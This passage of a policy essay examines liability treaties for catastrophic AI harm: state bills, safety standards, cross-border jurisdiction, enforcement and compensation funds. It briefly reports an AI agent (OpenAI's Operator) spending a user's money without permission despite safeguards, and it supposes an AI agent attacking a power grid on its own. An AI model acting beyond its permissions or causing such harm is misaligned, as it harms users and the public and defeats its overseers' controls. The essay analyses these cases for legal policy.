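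Consumer lawyers replied that courts can already consider good standards when they decide whether a company was careful, and that a special defence would hurt victims when the standards were bad. This argument is good under negligence law but weaker under strict liability, where a careful developer gets no credit in court and a liability cap may be the only reward for care. Business groups also opposed the bill, because they found its terms vague and thought it left industry out.

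In April 2025, the committee replaced the defence with a presumption of due care, but the bill stalled the next month. Its sponsor, the nonprofit Fathom, still planned to offer companies some legal protection in a new version, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). The bill returned in January 2026, passed the Assembly by 67 votes to 6 and became law on 9 September, as LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) records.

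The official summary of the final version, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), does not mention protection from liability. It gives a state agency until the start of 2028 to act on choosing and regulating independent verification organisations. California therefore seems to have kept independent verification but dropped liability protection as a reward for it.

Illinois considered a broader shield in SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*. A developer would not be liable for "critical harms" if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report, had followed the protocol before release, and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The bill defines critical harms as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage, involving either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or an AI acting on its own in a way that would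 be a crime if a human did it.

The blackout could well qualify. The wording resembles the maritime test, but a shipowner who wasn't reckless still pays up to its liability cap, whereas this developer would pay nothing. Strangely, the threshold also means that a developer might have to pay for an accident that did $900 million of damage but not for one that did $1 billion.

OpenAI initially backed the bill, saying it would reduce serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card", according to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026). Weil told Munis that companies would get near-total protection for meeting a weak requirement, and the law professor Anat Lior said that intent would be very hard to prove.

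In May 2026, OpenAI said it did not support the liability shield and that people had mistaken its silence on the provision for an endorsement. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed another bill, SB 315, which requires outside audits of developers' safety frameworks. The Illinois Senate sent SB 3444 back to its Assignments Committee on 22 May without a vote (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026).

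Other states have been more cautious. Connecticut's legislature passed a voluntary pilot for verifying AI systems, according to Fathom, while the Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) orders only a feasibility study. An Ohio bill would license verifiers. A Fathom director told legislators there that verified products might receive legal presumptions in court, according to Citizen Portal's *Fathom director Lauren Wilson urges voluntary independent verification for AI*.

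The RISE Act, proposed in Congress in 2025, would protect developers from liability for errors when licensed professionals use their products, if the developers publish detailed documentation. By contrast, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. A House draft would make it easier for victims to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

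California's legislature did not keep the liability shield, even though several frontier developers are based in the state. D and E have no such companies to protect, so they would have less reason to accept a shield.

### Which standards could a treaty use?

International technical standards are the most familiar option. Companies can already obtain certification under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI, which covers how a company organises its work but doesn't limit how dangerous a model may be. European standards bodies are writing more detailed standards to support the EU's AI Act, but they missed their 2025 deadlines, and the standards mostly concern particular high-risk uses.

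The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is closer to what a convention needs. Experts finished it in July 2025, and its safety chapter covers risks from the most capable models, including cyberattacks and loss of control. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. The code is voluntary, but from August 2026 the AI Act lets the European Commission fine companies that break the underlying duties. The code's main weakness is that each developer largely decides for itself how much risk is acceptable.

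The British and American AI safety institutes test frontier models under agreements with developers, but they don't certify that a model is safe. If passing their tests were worth $5 billion to a developer, the institutes would need legal powers, an appeals process and protection from political pressure. Country A's institute would also be judging a company from its own country, so countries D and E would want a say in the decision.

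Developers' own safety frameworks are the easiest standards to obtain. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large frontier developers to publish theirs. The San Francisco Public Press article *California’s AI safety law beats New York’s to finish line* reports that the final law dropped liability provisions and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per event, even for one that causes $1 billion in damage. A company that wrote its own standard could lower it, so a treaty should not cap a company's liability for following its own standard unless outsiders had approved it.

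The Illinois bill accepted two of these options as substitutes for its own requirements. A developer with a broadly similar protocol could agree to be bound by the EU's rules or let a federal agency evaluate its models. The wording did not require the developer to follow the EU's rules or to do well in the evaluation.

### Can the standards keep up with the models?

Haykel warns that an audit could become obsolete within weeks or months, and the revised nuclear treaties took almost 18 years to enter into force. Drafters therefore shouldn't put technical tests in the treaty itself. A better model is the main convention on safety at sea, under which most technical amendments take effect automatically unless enough states object by a deadline.

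A treaty could also set the goal and let the methods change. The FRONTIER Act, a proposal in Congress, would set the goal of "adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk" and license competing organisations to verify it, according to Fathom. But Haykel fears that verifiers competing for customers would lower their standards, and that officials wouldn't know enough to notice. The convention's fund could choose and pay the verifiers instead. It would have a reason to choose strict ones, because it would lose money if they were too lenient.

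Certificates would need to expire quickly too. Under the original version of SB 813, the shield depended only on whether a model had a certificate when the injury happened. Opponents pointed out that it would hold even if the certifier had already begun to revoke the certificate. A convention could suspend the liability cap from when a developer learns of a serious new weakness until it fixes the weakness or withdraws the model.

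### Who writes the standards?

A report by Cutinello on the news site The Daily Line described SB 3444 as an OpenAI initiative. Fathom, the sponsor of SB 813, considered itself one of the few organisations qualified to become a certifier. Neither fact proves bad faith, and a standard written without industry engineers would probably be poor. But if a company helps write the standard that decides whether it owes $5 billion, someone independent should have the final say.

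American negligence law already has a safeguard against lax industry standards. In 1932, a court held a tugboat owner liable for not having a working radio receiver, although most tugboats lacked one, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) uses the case to argue that reasonable practice can override common practice. Making compliance with a standard a complete defence would take this power away from courts, while a cap on liability would still leave victims with some compensation if the standard was too low.

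Kierans and colleagues want to link certification to liability caps. They cite the Price-Anderson Act as evidence that a cap can persuade companies to adopt rigorous standards voluntarily. The example is weaker than it sounds, because American reactors need a licence whether or not their owners want the cap.

### When a certified model is still dangerous

A developer can meet a standard that measures the wrong thing. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japanese nuclear regulation before the Fukushima disaster, which found that formal compliance hid a habit of "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts. In a much smaller AI example from Haykel, OpenAI's Operator agent spent $31.43 of a journalist's money on eggs without permission, although OpenAI had built safeguards against such purchases and cleared the agent for limited release.

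This objection is the most serious because updating the standards faster and having independent authors write them would not remove it. Nobody yet knows how to test for everything a frontier model might do, so the blackout might come from behaviour that no auditor thought to look for.

A convention could apply the cap only to dangers that auditors had tested. If they had checked whether the agent would attack a power grid and found good safeguards, the developer would owe at most $5 billion for the blackout. If nobody had checked, the developer would owe everything it could pay. Lawyers would argue about which danger had caused the accident, but developers would have a reason to pay for tests that no standard yet required.

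## Which court would decide, under which law, and would other countries enforce the judgment?

Liability rules do little for the factory owner in D unless a court will hear her claim and someone can make the developer in A pay. Private international law, which governs private disputes that cross borders, separates jurisdiction (which court may hear a case), applicable law (which country's law the court uses) and enforcement (whether courts in other countries will give effect to the judgment). A court in D could hear her claim, apply D's law and award her $2 million, but a court in A could still refuse to enforce the judgment.

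### When a court in D can hear the claim

If A and D are both in the EU, the EU's main law on jurisdiction, the Brussels I bis Regulation, lets the factory owner sue either in A, where the developer is based, or in D, where the blackout ruined her machinery.

If A is the United States or China, the regulation mostly doesn't apply, because it covers defendants from outside the EU only in a few situations, such as disputes over consumer or employment contracts (Henckel, 2023, *Issues of conflicting laws*). The factory owner has no contract with the developer, so D's law decides whether she can sue there, and national laws on this vary greatly. French law lets a French citizen sue a foreign company in France even if the dispute has no other connection with the country. But courts abroad often refuse to enforce a judgment if the claimant's nationality was the court's only basis for hearing the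 case.

The AI Act imposes duties on developers outside the EU, but someone harmed by a breach may have no EU court that can hear their claim. Henckel considers this the main gap in the EU's approach to AI disputes. The EU's data protection law avoids the problem with its own jurisdiction rule, but that rule overlaps with Brussels I bis, the EU's general regulation on jurisdiction, and leaves a confusing choice of courts. Henckel suggests that a similar rule for AI could apply only to cases Brussels I bis doesn't cover.

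Since *International Shoe v. Washington* (1945), the U.S. Supreme Court has required a defendant to have "minimum contacts" with the place where it is sued, so that companies don't have to defend themselves in places they never chose to do business. In 2011, the Court held that a worker in New Jersey could not sue a British manufacturer there over a machine that had injured his hand, because the company had sold it through an American distributor and had not targeted New Jersey. In 2021, it let accident victims sue Ford in their home states over cars first sold elsewhere, because Ford did a great deal of business in those states.

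If D were an American state, the developer's sales there would therefore matter a lot. A developer with thousands of customers in D would resemble Ford, even though the harmful agent came from a firm in C, while a developer with no customers there would be more like the British manufacturer. The factory owner could argue that the agent had targeted D's power grid, but a court might not treat the agent's choice of target as the developer's own. Congress may be able to help her, because the Supreme Court held in *Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization* (2025) that the limits on state courts don't apply in the same way to federal courts. The Court did not decide how far Congress could go.

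She could avoid all this by suing in A, but courts there might refuse the case and leave her to sue at home. American judges can dismiss a case if they think a foreign court is better placed to hear it. In 1986, a federal judge in New York dismissed the claims of the Bhopal gas disaster victims on this ground, on the condition that Union Carbide accepted the authority of India's courts. An EU court generally can't dismiss a claim against a company based in its own country because a foreign court is better placed to hear it.

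### Whose law applies

A court in D doesn't necessarily apply D's law. For most injury claims, EU courts choose the law under a regulation called Rome II, normally applying the law of the country where the damage occurred. Henckel sees this rule as a major advantage because the court doesn't have to decide where an AI agent "was" when it acted. The model ran in B and the deployer was in C, but the machinery was in D, so D's law would govern a claim against the deployer.

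The shopkeeper's lost sales are harder to locate because nothing physical was damaged. The loss might have occurred where the payments failed, where he has his bank account or where he lives. All three are probably in E for a small shop, but they may not be for an online retailer with a bank in D and customers in twenty countries. The choice of location could decide the claim, since some countries' laws allow much more compensation for purely economic loss than others do.

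A claim that the developer's model was defective falls under a separate rule for products. If the developer and the victim are based in different countries and haven't agreed on a law, the court works through a list:

1. It applies the law of the country where the victim lives, if the product was on sale there.
2. Otherwise, it applies the law of the country where someone acquired the product, if it was on sale there.
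3. Otherwise, it applies the law of the country where the damage occurred, again if the product was on sale there.
4. If the developer could not reasonably have foreseen sales in the country this process selects, the law of the developer's own country applies instead.

If the developer sells its model in D, the court applies D's law to the factory owner's claim against it. If the developer sells only in C, the court might apply C's law, although the list is poorly suited to bystanders like her, who never acquired the model. The court could then apply C's law to the developer and D's law to the deployer in the same trial.

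An AI agent could also start selling a product in a new country on its own. The developer might say it could not have foreseen this. Henckel replies that AI products operate worldwide, and that a developer can limit the languages and countries where its system works.

Courts in France, Spain, the Netherlands and four other EU members use a different list, from the 1973 Hague Convention on the Law Applicable to Products Liability, which takes priority over Rome II. Under the convention, they look for a country with at least two connections to the case. The factory owner lives in D and suffered the damage there, so D's law would normally apply. But it is unclear whether the convention covers AI. Its definition of a product doesn't mention software, and its official commentary refers to products made or changed "by the hand of man". Henckel thinks that including AI would fit the convention's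 purpose, since people set a system's initial parameters even if it later learns by itself.

### The European Parliament's attempt

In October 2020, the European Parliament proposed a regulation that would have made operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable for harm those systems caused in the EU. For other AI systems, liability would have depended on fault, and the law of the member state where the harm occurred would have set the time limits for claims and the amount of compensation.

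Jan von Hein, a German specialist in private international law, thought the European Parliament's draft was worse than the existing law. In *Forward to the Past* (von Hein, 2020), he objected that it applied the law of the place of harm without the exceptions in Rome II. Courts could not apply the law of a country where both parties lived, or of another country with a much closer connection to the case. Nor could the parties choose a law to replace the strict liability rules. Consumers would lose Rome II's product liability rule, which usually applies the law of their home country. He compared the draft to American rules of the 1930s and wondered whether its drafters knew that Rome II existed, since they never mentioned it.

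His objections are strongest for people injured while travelling. A German tourist hurt by a German company's robot in Spain would reasonably expect German law to apply. The objections are weaker for a blackout, because most of its victims live where the damage occurs.

The draft also left unclear whether the damage, the operator, the activity or the victim had to be located in the EU for it to apply. *The EU's Upcoming Regulatory Framework on Artificial Intelligence and its Impact* (2021), a commentary from the European Association of Private International Law (EAPIL), raised this question and added that courts would still need the ordinary rules when people other than the operator shared liability, as they might in the invented case.

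The European Commission left these rules out of the two liability directives it proposed in 2022, which Henckel calls a possible "blessing in disguise". Only the product liability directive survived. Poesen (2025) writes in *Jigsaw Pieces Falling into Place* that it has no territorial rule, so Rome II decides when it applies. He argues that the directive and the AI Act should have consistent reach if they are to work together. In the invented case, their reach might differ, because the AI Act can cover a foreign system when people in D use its output, while Rome II could apply the law of C or A to the factory owner's claim, and the directive may not exist in those countries.

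Specialists disagree about how much the existing rules need to be fixed. Henckel thinks the rules on applicable law work well for AI and that only those on jurisdiction need attention. Fossati's *AI Systems and Product Liability in the EU* (2025) proposes new rules on both, to balance protection from serious harm against the free movement of AI systems within the EU.

### Harm in forty countries at once

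If the blackout had spread to forty countries, the place-of-damage rule could have required a court to apply forty different laws, even if it heard every claim itself. The judge would then have had to learn how each country treats negligence, lost profits and time limits.

A single victim may also suffer harm in many places. For some harms on the internet, the EU's top court lets the victim sue in each affected country for the part of the loss suffered there, which lawyers call the mosaic approach. A bank that lost $400 million evenly across forty countries would need forty lawsuits for $10 million each to recover it all under this approach. An expert told the European Parliament that victims in virtual worlds should instead be able to sue where their lives are centred, according to *Private International Law Aspects of the Digital Economy* (2024) by the Hague Conference on Private International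 Law (HCCH), an intergovernmental organisation that drafts treaties on these subjects. For a bank, the equivalent would probably be its head office.

Separate lawsuits also favor victims whose courts finish first, because the developer's money may run out. If courts in D awarded $10 billion before courts in E ruled, the developer would have nothing left for victims in E unless a bankruptcy court divided its assets between the two groups.

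The HCCH has a draft convention on what courts should do when related cases are under way in several countries. Its *Conclusions & Decisions* (2026) records that HCCH members will decide in 2027 whether to start formal negotiations on the draft, which would begin that October or November at the earliest.

### Would A enforce a judgment from D?

The broadest modern treaty on enforcing court judgments is HCCH's *Convention on the Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Judgments* (2019), usually called the Hague Judgments Convention. A court in one member state must enforce a qualifying judgment from another without reconsidering who should have won. The convention covers most civil and commercial cases, with no exception for AI. It excludes defamation, so it would not help someone like the Australian mayor whom ChatGPT falsely linked to bribery. It also excludes privacy claims, the activities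 of armed forces and temporary orders, such as a freeze on the developer's bank accounts.

But the convention would probably not help the factory owner, even if both A and D belonged to it. Her judgment must meet one of the convention's tests for a sufficient connection with D. The table shows the most relevant tests.

| Connection with D | Would her judgment qualify? |
|---|---|
| The developer is incorporated, has its headquarters or mainly does business in D | No, because all of these are in A |
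| The developer has a branch in D, and the claim arises from that branch's activities | Only if the branch was involved, and a separate subsidiary doesn't count |
| The developer accepted the court's authority, or argued its case without disputing it in time | Only if it chose to, or its lawyers made a mistake |
| The act that directly caused injury or damage to physical property took place in D | Probably not, because the companies acted in A, B and C |

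Under Rome II, courts apply the law of the place where the damage occurred, but the convention's last test favours judgments from the place where the harmful act occurred. The factory owner could argue that the agent acted in D when its commands reached the grid. That argument is reasonable but too uncertain to rely on for a $2 million claim. The shopkeeper can't use this test because his loss is purely economic.

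A judgment from C might meet the test for the deployer, which gave the agent its task in C. But the deployer may have little money, and the developer would argue that it made its decisions in A. A judgment from A's courts needs no treaty to be enforced in A, so the convention is least useful in claims against the developer, where victims most need it.

### Which countries have joined?

The convention covers relatively few of the countries where frontier developers are based. The Dutch government's treaty database lists it as in force for the EU (except Denmark), the United Kingdom, Ukraine, Uruguay, Albania, Montenegro and Andorra (Verdragenbank, *Convention on the recognition and enforcement of foreign judgments*). Kosovo ratified it on 30 November 2026 (HCCH, *Kosovo ratifies the 2005 Choice of Court and 2019 Judgments Conventions*, 2026), and the convention normally takes effect for a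 country about a year after ratification.

The United States signed the 2019 Hague Judgments Convention in March 2022 but has not ratified it, and China has not signed. A victim who wins a judgment abroad against an American or Chinese developer therefore depends on national law to enforce it in the developer's home country. Most American states have statutes that let their courts enforce foreign money judgments, with exceptions. Chinese courts generally require a treaty or evidence that the other country would enforce Chinese judgments in return.

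Even if both countries joined, they might not be bound to every other member. A member can refuse treaty relations with a new member, so the EU controls which countries' judgments it must enforce under the convention, according to Lexology's *Hague Judgments Convention* (2022). A member can also exclude a specific subject if it has a strong interest in doing so. Country A could join and exclude claims against AI developers, but other members would then have no duty to enforce A's judgments on those claims.

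### On what grounds could A refuse?

A court in A can refuse to enforce a judgment even if it meets one of the tests. The developer could show that it had too little notice of the case, that the claimant obtained the judgment by fraud, or that the judgment conflicts with one from A's own courts. It could also argue that enforcement would clearly violate A's public policy, for example because the original case fell short of fundamental standards of fairness or because enforcement would threaten A's security or sovereignty.

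The security exception could matter a lot for AI. Suppose the court in D had ordered the developer to hand over its safety tests and presumed the model was defective when the developer refused. A's government might argue that the tests were state secrets and that the judgment punished the company for protecting them. If A's judges agreed, they would refuse to enforce the judgment because of the same disclosure rules that had helped the victim win, and she could not collect in A.

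The developer could also sue first, asking a court in A to declare that it owed the factory owner nothing. If the dispute had a close connection with A, that court could postpone or refuse enforcement of her later judgment from D while the first case was pending. The developer would need to bring a separate case against each victim, so this tactic is more useful against a few large claimants than against a million shopkeepers.

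Article 10 of the Hague convention lets a court refuse to enforce any part of an award that exceeds the claimant's actual loss, including punitive damages. If a near miss caused $10 million in losses and led to Weil's $4 billion punitive award, A could enforce the $10 million and refuse the rest. Turning the award into a charge payable to an international fund might not help, because the Hague convention doesn't cover tax or administrative matters. An AI convention would need its own rule for collecting the charge.

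If A's government had developed the model itself, it could often claim state immunity, and the Hague convention leaves that defence untouched.

### What the Hague Conference is doing about AI

HCCH is the obvious place to negotiate better rules on these questions, but it has barely started on AI. The AI section of its January 2026 report, *Private International Law Aspects of the Digital Economy*, has only three paragraphs, and much of it concerns contracts made by automated systems. The section notes that the EU's AI Act and Product Liability Directive leave open how existing rules on jurisdiction and applicable law should work in AI disputes. The secretariat proposed to keep monitoring the subject. It has limited staff and gives priority to digital currencies, carbon markets and digital tokens.

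The members accepted this in March 2026, at a meeting that included the United States and China. The secretariat will monitor AI, "subject to available resources", and report in 2027. Anything more ambitious, including a new legal framework, would need a separate decision. The council next meets in March 2027. An HCCH treaty on AI is unlikely to help victims soon, given that the talks that eventually produced the Hague Judgments Convention began in 1992.

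### One court for everyone

Liability treaties usually avoid most of these problems by naming in advance which court will hear claims and requiring every member country to enforce its judgments. Under the Paris Convention on nuclear liability, that is normally a court in the country where the accident happened, which tends to be the operator's country because nuclear accidents usually happen at the plant. The court applies the treaty and uses its own country's law for anything the treaty doesn't cover, so it doesn't have to apply the laws of many different countries. It can also divide a limited amount of money fairly among all the victims, instead of favoring those who sue first.

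The drawback is that foreign victims have to sue abroad. If an AI convention chose A's courts, the factory owner would need a lawyer there, translations of her evidence and perhaps several trips. That might be worthwhile for the $800,000 she could receive under the earlier illustrative scheme, but the shopkeeper would not do it for $2,000. Both might also doubt that judges in A would be fair to foreigners suing one of the country's most valuable companies. The revised Paris Convention reduces the burden by letting a government bring claims for citizens who agree.

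An AI convention could not simply copy the nuclear rule, which gives jurisdiction to the courts of the country where the accident happened, because the blackout has no single location. The drafters would have to name the country whose courts would decide or choose another rule.

The main oil spill treaty offers a model for an AI convention. Victims sue in a country where the pollution caused damage, so a fisherman can usually go to court at home. Other member countries must enforce the judgment unless it was obtained by fraud or the shipowner had no fair chance to defend itself. Once the owner has deposited the maximum it can owe under the treaty with a court, that court alone decides how to divide the money among the victims.

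In the invented case, the factory owner would sue in D and the shopkeeper in E, and one court or the convention's fund would divide the money. The developer would object that it had to defend itself in several countries, before judges who might sympathise with local victims. Courts in D and E could also disagree about what caused the blackout. Requiring the courts to start from the same independent investigators' findings would reduce that risk. Making the developer hire lawyers in several countries is also easier to justify than making every victim hire one in A.

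Arbitration awards are easier to enforce than court judgments because more than 170 countries, including the United States and China, belong to a 1958 treaty on enforcing them. But both sides must agree to arbitrate, and the blackout's victims never had a contract with the developer that could have included such an agreement. An international claims body could handle far more cases than a court, as the UN commission for losses from Iraq's 1990 invasion of Kuwait did. That commission paid about $52 billion, but it took three decades to finish paying, even though it could draw on Iraq's oil revenue.

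## What could be done about developers in states that stay out?

A treaty binds only the states that join it. If a developer's home state never joins, its courts don't have to enforce a judgment from a member state, its government owes the compensation scheme nothing, and the developer pays no levy. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI, and that all fifty top-ranked models come from them. If both countries stayed out, a convention could have almost no frontier developers to hold liable.

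Suppose B, C, D and E join without A, and the developer keeps $1 billion of its $10 billion in those four countries. Their courts can seize that $1 billion. The industry fund is empty because the other frontier developers are outside too. The larger public contribution was to come from A, so the member states owe at most the $1.9 billion that all members were to share. Victims receive $2.9 billion, or about 6 cents per dollar of loss, and the factory owner gets $116,000 for her $2 million of machinery.

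Developers in member states might also leave. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a warning to American policymakers that developers "may be forced to relocate overseas". Companies have a reason to exaggerate this danger, and moving the hardware is expensive. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, a cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $3–5 billion and needs 130–180 megawatts of power. Moving the company that legally owns the model is much cheaper, which is another reason to base liability on where managers actually run the company.

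### Conditions for selling in member countries

Members can't tax or license a developer in A, but they can decide who sells to their citizens. A market-access condition would work like this:

1. The developer registers its model with an authority in any member state and shows that an approved insurer covers it.
2. It pays its share into the industry fund.
3. It names a representative in a member state who can receive court papers and official orders.
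4. It agrees in writing that members' courts can hear claims for harm in their countries.
5. The authority lists the model. Cloud companies and deployers in member states may use only listed models, and regulators fine those that use others.
6. After an accident, victims claim from the developer or directly from its insurer. A developer that refuses to pay a final judgment loses its listing.

The fourth step could help even in A. Under most American states' statutes on foreign judgments, courts can enforce a judgment on the basis that the defendant had already agreed to the foreign court's authority. The developer might argue that it made its promise to a regulator, not to the factory owner, so members should also require it to keep some money where their courts can seize it.

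The table applies the conditions to the illustrative scheme, on the assumption that levies on foreign developers fill the fund. Filling it would take longer if members charged levies only on sales in their own countries.

| Source | A stays out, no conditions | A stays out, developer accepts the conditions | A joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | Nothing | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Developer's own money | $1 billion | $1 billion | $4.5 billion |
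| Industry fund | Nothing | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| States | $1.9 billion | $1.9 billion | $5 billion |
| Total | $2.9 billion | $13.4 billion | $20 billion |
| Per dollar of loss | 6 cents | 27 cents | 40 cents |

Most of the improvement comes from the fund, so members should put more effort into collecting the levy than into chasing the developer's assets.

Oil tankers already face a similar rule. Members of the main oil spill treaty must ensure that any ship carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil has insurance when it enters or leaves their ports, whatever flag it flies. Owners from states outside the treaty can get an insurance certificate from any member state. The rule works because tankers have to come into port, where inspectors can ask to see the certificate.

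The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer restricted trade with non-parties in ozone-depleting chemicals and products containing them. Every UN member eventually joined, although aid to poorer countries and the arrival of substitutes also helped. The parties also considered banning products made with the chemicals but not containing them, and decided in 1993 that this wasn't feasible. AI would raise the same difficulty, because a customs officer can't tell whether an engineer used an unlisted model to design a car.

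### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries. It would set minimum standards for regulating civilian AI, then check whether each country had put them into law and could enforce them. Only participating states, not the organisation, would have the power to punish uncertified countries. They would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from those countries, and could also refuse to export specialised chips and other AI inputs to them.

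In the stronger version, a country must write these trade restrictions into its own law before it can get a certificate. Governments usually prefer to let others punish outsiders, but under this rule a government that was lenient with an outsider would risk losing its own certificate. Enforcement would therefore continue unless states agreed to stop it.

The report sketches standards under which each country would license models trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data centres could not serve unlicensed developers. National regulators would inspect their own companies, so a frontier developer would not have to show its secrets to foreigners. A small state could ask the organisation to inspect on its behalf. The states with the most advanced AI industries might get reserved seats on the board,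 as the leading nuclear states do at the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Trager and colleagues took the design from aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering. The American aviation regulator can ban a country's airlines if that country's safety oversight falls below international standards. Ports can detain or turn away ships from states that break the main maritime rules. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, publishes lists of countries with weak controls. The share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, although Trager and colleagues admit that it is hard to tell whether money laundering fell.

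They also warn that under the stronger version, if one or two key markets left, others might follow until little of the scheme remained. They therefore suggest that a smaller group of like-minded states could start first. Such a group would be quicker to set up and would share information more readily, but outsiders would have less reason to regard its standards as legitimate.

Later writers have mostly liked the trade element. Scholefield and colleagues compare it to the EU's AI Act, which keeps non-compliant systems out of the EU market, and rank trade as one of the two most promising incentives for joining a safety treaty. They expect such a scheme to put strong pressure on other countries if the United States and China adopt it, but this helps little when those two are the countries staying out.

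Many of the likely founding members would fail their own test until they passed new laws. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the rules of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that host no frontier developer. Only 22% of the relevant provisions were in binding law, and none of the jurisdictions outside the EU legally required developers to have their models evaluated.

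Trager and colleagues describe their scheme as covering standards, licensing and liability, but on liability they mainly ask national legislators to penalise irresponsible development and release. A convention could add compulsory insurance and payments into the compensation fund to the standard that countries must meet for certification. For compensation, however, judging companies works better than judging countries, because a country-based test shuts out a developer whose country refuses to join, even if the developer is willing to buy insurance and pay into the fund. Members could admit developers from certified countries automatically and let others qualify individually.

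### How large must the market be?

A developer will accept the conditions if its profit from member countries exceeds the yearly cost of complying. If R is its revenue there, m the share of that revenue it keeps as profit, and C the cost, it complies when:

**m × R > C**

Suppose the developer keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar of sales. It pays $40 million a year for a $500 million insurance policy and $10 million for audits and a representative, and it expects to lose at most another $10 million a year in damages. If the fund also charges 1% of sales in member countries, the developer complies once those sales pass about $316 million. If the fund instead charges 1% of worldwide revenue, and that revenue is $40 billion, the threshold rises to $2.3 billion.

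On these figures, a few rich countries would be enough. But the result depends heavily on how dangerous a developer's AI is. A developer that put the yearly chance of a $10 billion liability at 5% would expect to lose $500 million a year and would need a much larger market to stay. The most dangerous developers would therefore be the most likely to withdraw, which would help members only if it also removed the danger to them. A developer might also refuse a condition that is cheap to meet because it fears that every other country will copy it.

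Some developers have changed their products to meet foreign rules, while others have withheld them. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy in 2023 after an order from the privacy regulator, then made changes and returned within about a month. In 2024, Meta kept new Llama models that could process images out of the EU because it considered the rules too uncertain. OpenAI's changes cost little, and Meta had little direct revenue to lose from a model it gave away. A single certificate valid in every member country would give developers more reason to comply, since companies already value certification for easier access to foreign markets and lower duplicate costs, according to *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026).

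Schwab and colleagues describe a related dispute about the reach of EU rules. One side thinks the rules will change little outside Europe, because developers can keep the same model everywhere and give European customers better paperwork. The other side replies that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and that a separate version for each market would cost too much. This problem matters less for a liability treaty. A developer can easily limit its insurance and levies to member countries, but victims in D only need it to pay for harm in D. Because the same model runs everywhere, any precaution the developer takes to avoid those claims also protects people outside the member countries.

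### Would the conditions survive world trade rules?

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally stop a country from treating foreign suppliers worse than its own, or one member's suppliers worse than another's. Exceptions cover measures needed to protect life or health, provided the country isn't discriminating arbitrarily or using the measures as cover for protecting its own industry. Trager and colleagues think controls on AI products and inputs would probably qualify. Trade judges would weigh how important the aim is, how much the measure contributes to it, how far it restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available.

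Compulsory insurance fits this test less well than a safety inspection does. A would argue that insurance pays people after an accident but does not protect anyone's life. Members could answer that liability makes developers more careful, but they would need evidence, and the evidence on insurance is mixed. Their case would be stronger if the listing also required a safety audit.

A blanket ban on AI from uncertified countries would invite a challenge under WTO rules. A condition that any developer can meet would largely avoid this problem, though members would also have to impose the same insurance and levies on their own developers. In 1998, the WTO's appeals body ruled against an American ban on shrimp from countries without approved rules for protecting sea turtles. The ban had excluded even shrimp caught with the right equipment if the boat came from an uncertified country. The United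 States made the scheme more flexible and won a second ruling in 2001.

Requiring a local representative could conflict with trade law. The International Center for Law & Economics (2025) argues that a draft EU cybersecurity scheme probably breaches the WTO agreement on services by requiring a local presence. A convention could reduce this risk by letting a law firm or an insurer act as the representative, so that the developer would not have to open an office.

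Members might also rely on the exception for national security, which covers action that a state "considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. A WTO panel held in 2019 that a state can't be the sole judge of whether the exception applies, and a levy to compensate shopkeepers would be hard to justify as a security measure. But a challenge to the levy would take years. After the WTO's appeals body lost its quorum in December 2019, a losing state could stall a ruling by filing an appeal that the body was unable to hear.

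### What retaliation should members expect?

A powerful state can pressure another into dropping a levy without winning a trade case. In June 2025, President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on large technology companies, and Canada dropped the tax within days. The US government would see a levy on American AI developers as very similar. Several countries acting together would be harder to pressure, but each would be tempted to make a separate deal.

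A state that stays out could also withhold its developers' models. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The company couldn't quickly separate users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. Foreign users regained access to Fable on 1 July. The reported reason for the requirement was a security weakness, but businesses in allied countries had lost, without warning, a tool they depended on.

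Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to frontier models is becoming part of a country's cyber defence, so a country that drove a developer away might become easier to attack. They also point out that American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, which gives them a reason not to leave foreign markets. However, the June order showed that a government can override a company's commercial interest.

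Cutting off customers also hurts A. Woodward and Rogoyski recall that Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own satellite navigation systems because the United States could deny them GPS. Repeated threats over AI would push customers towards rival suppliers in the same way. Members could prepare by phasing in the conditions and keeping copies of capable open-weight models, along with the computers to run them. However, these models are also the hardest to cover in a liability treaty.

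### Open-weight models and remote access

A market-access condition threatens to take away sales, and a developer that gives its model away has few to lose.

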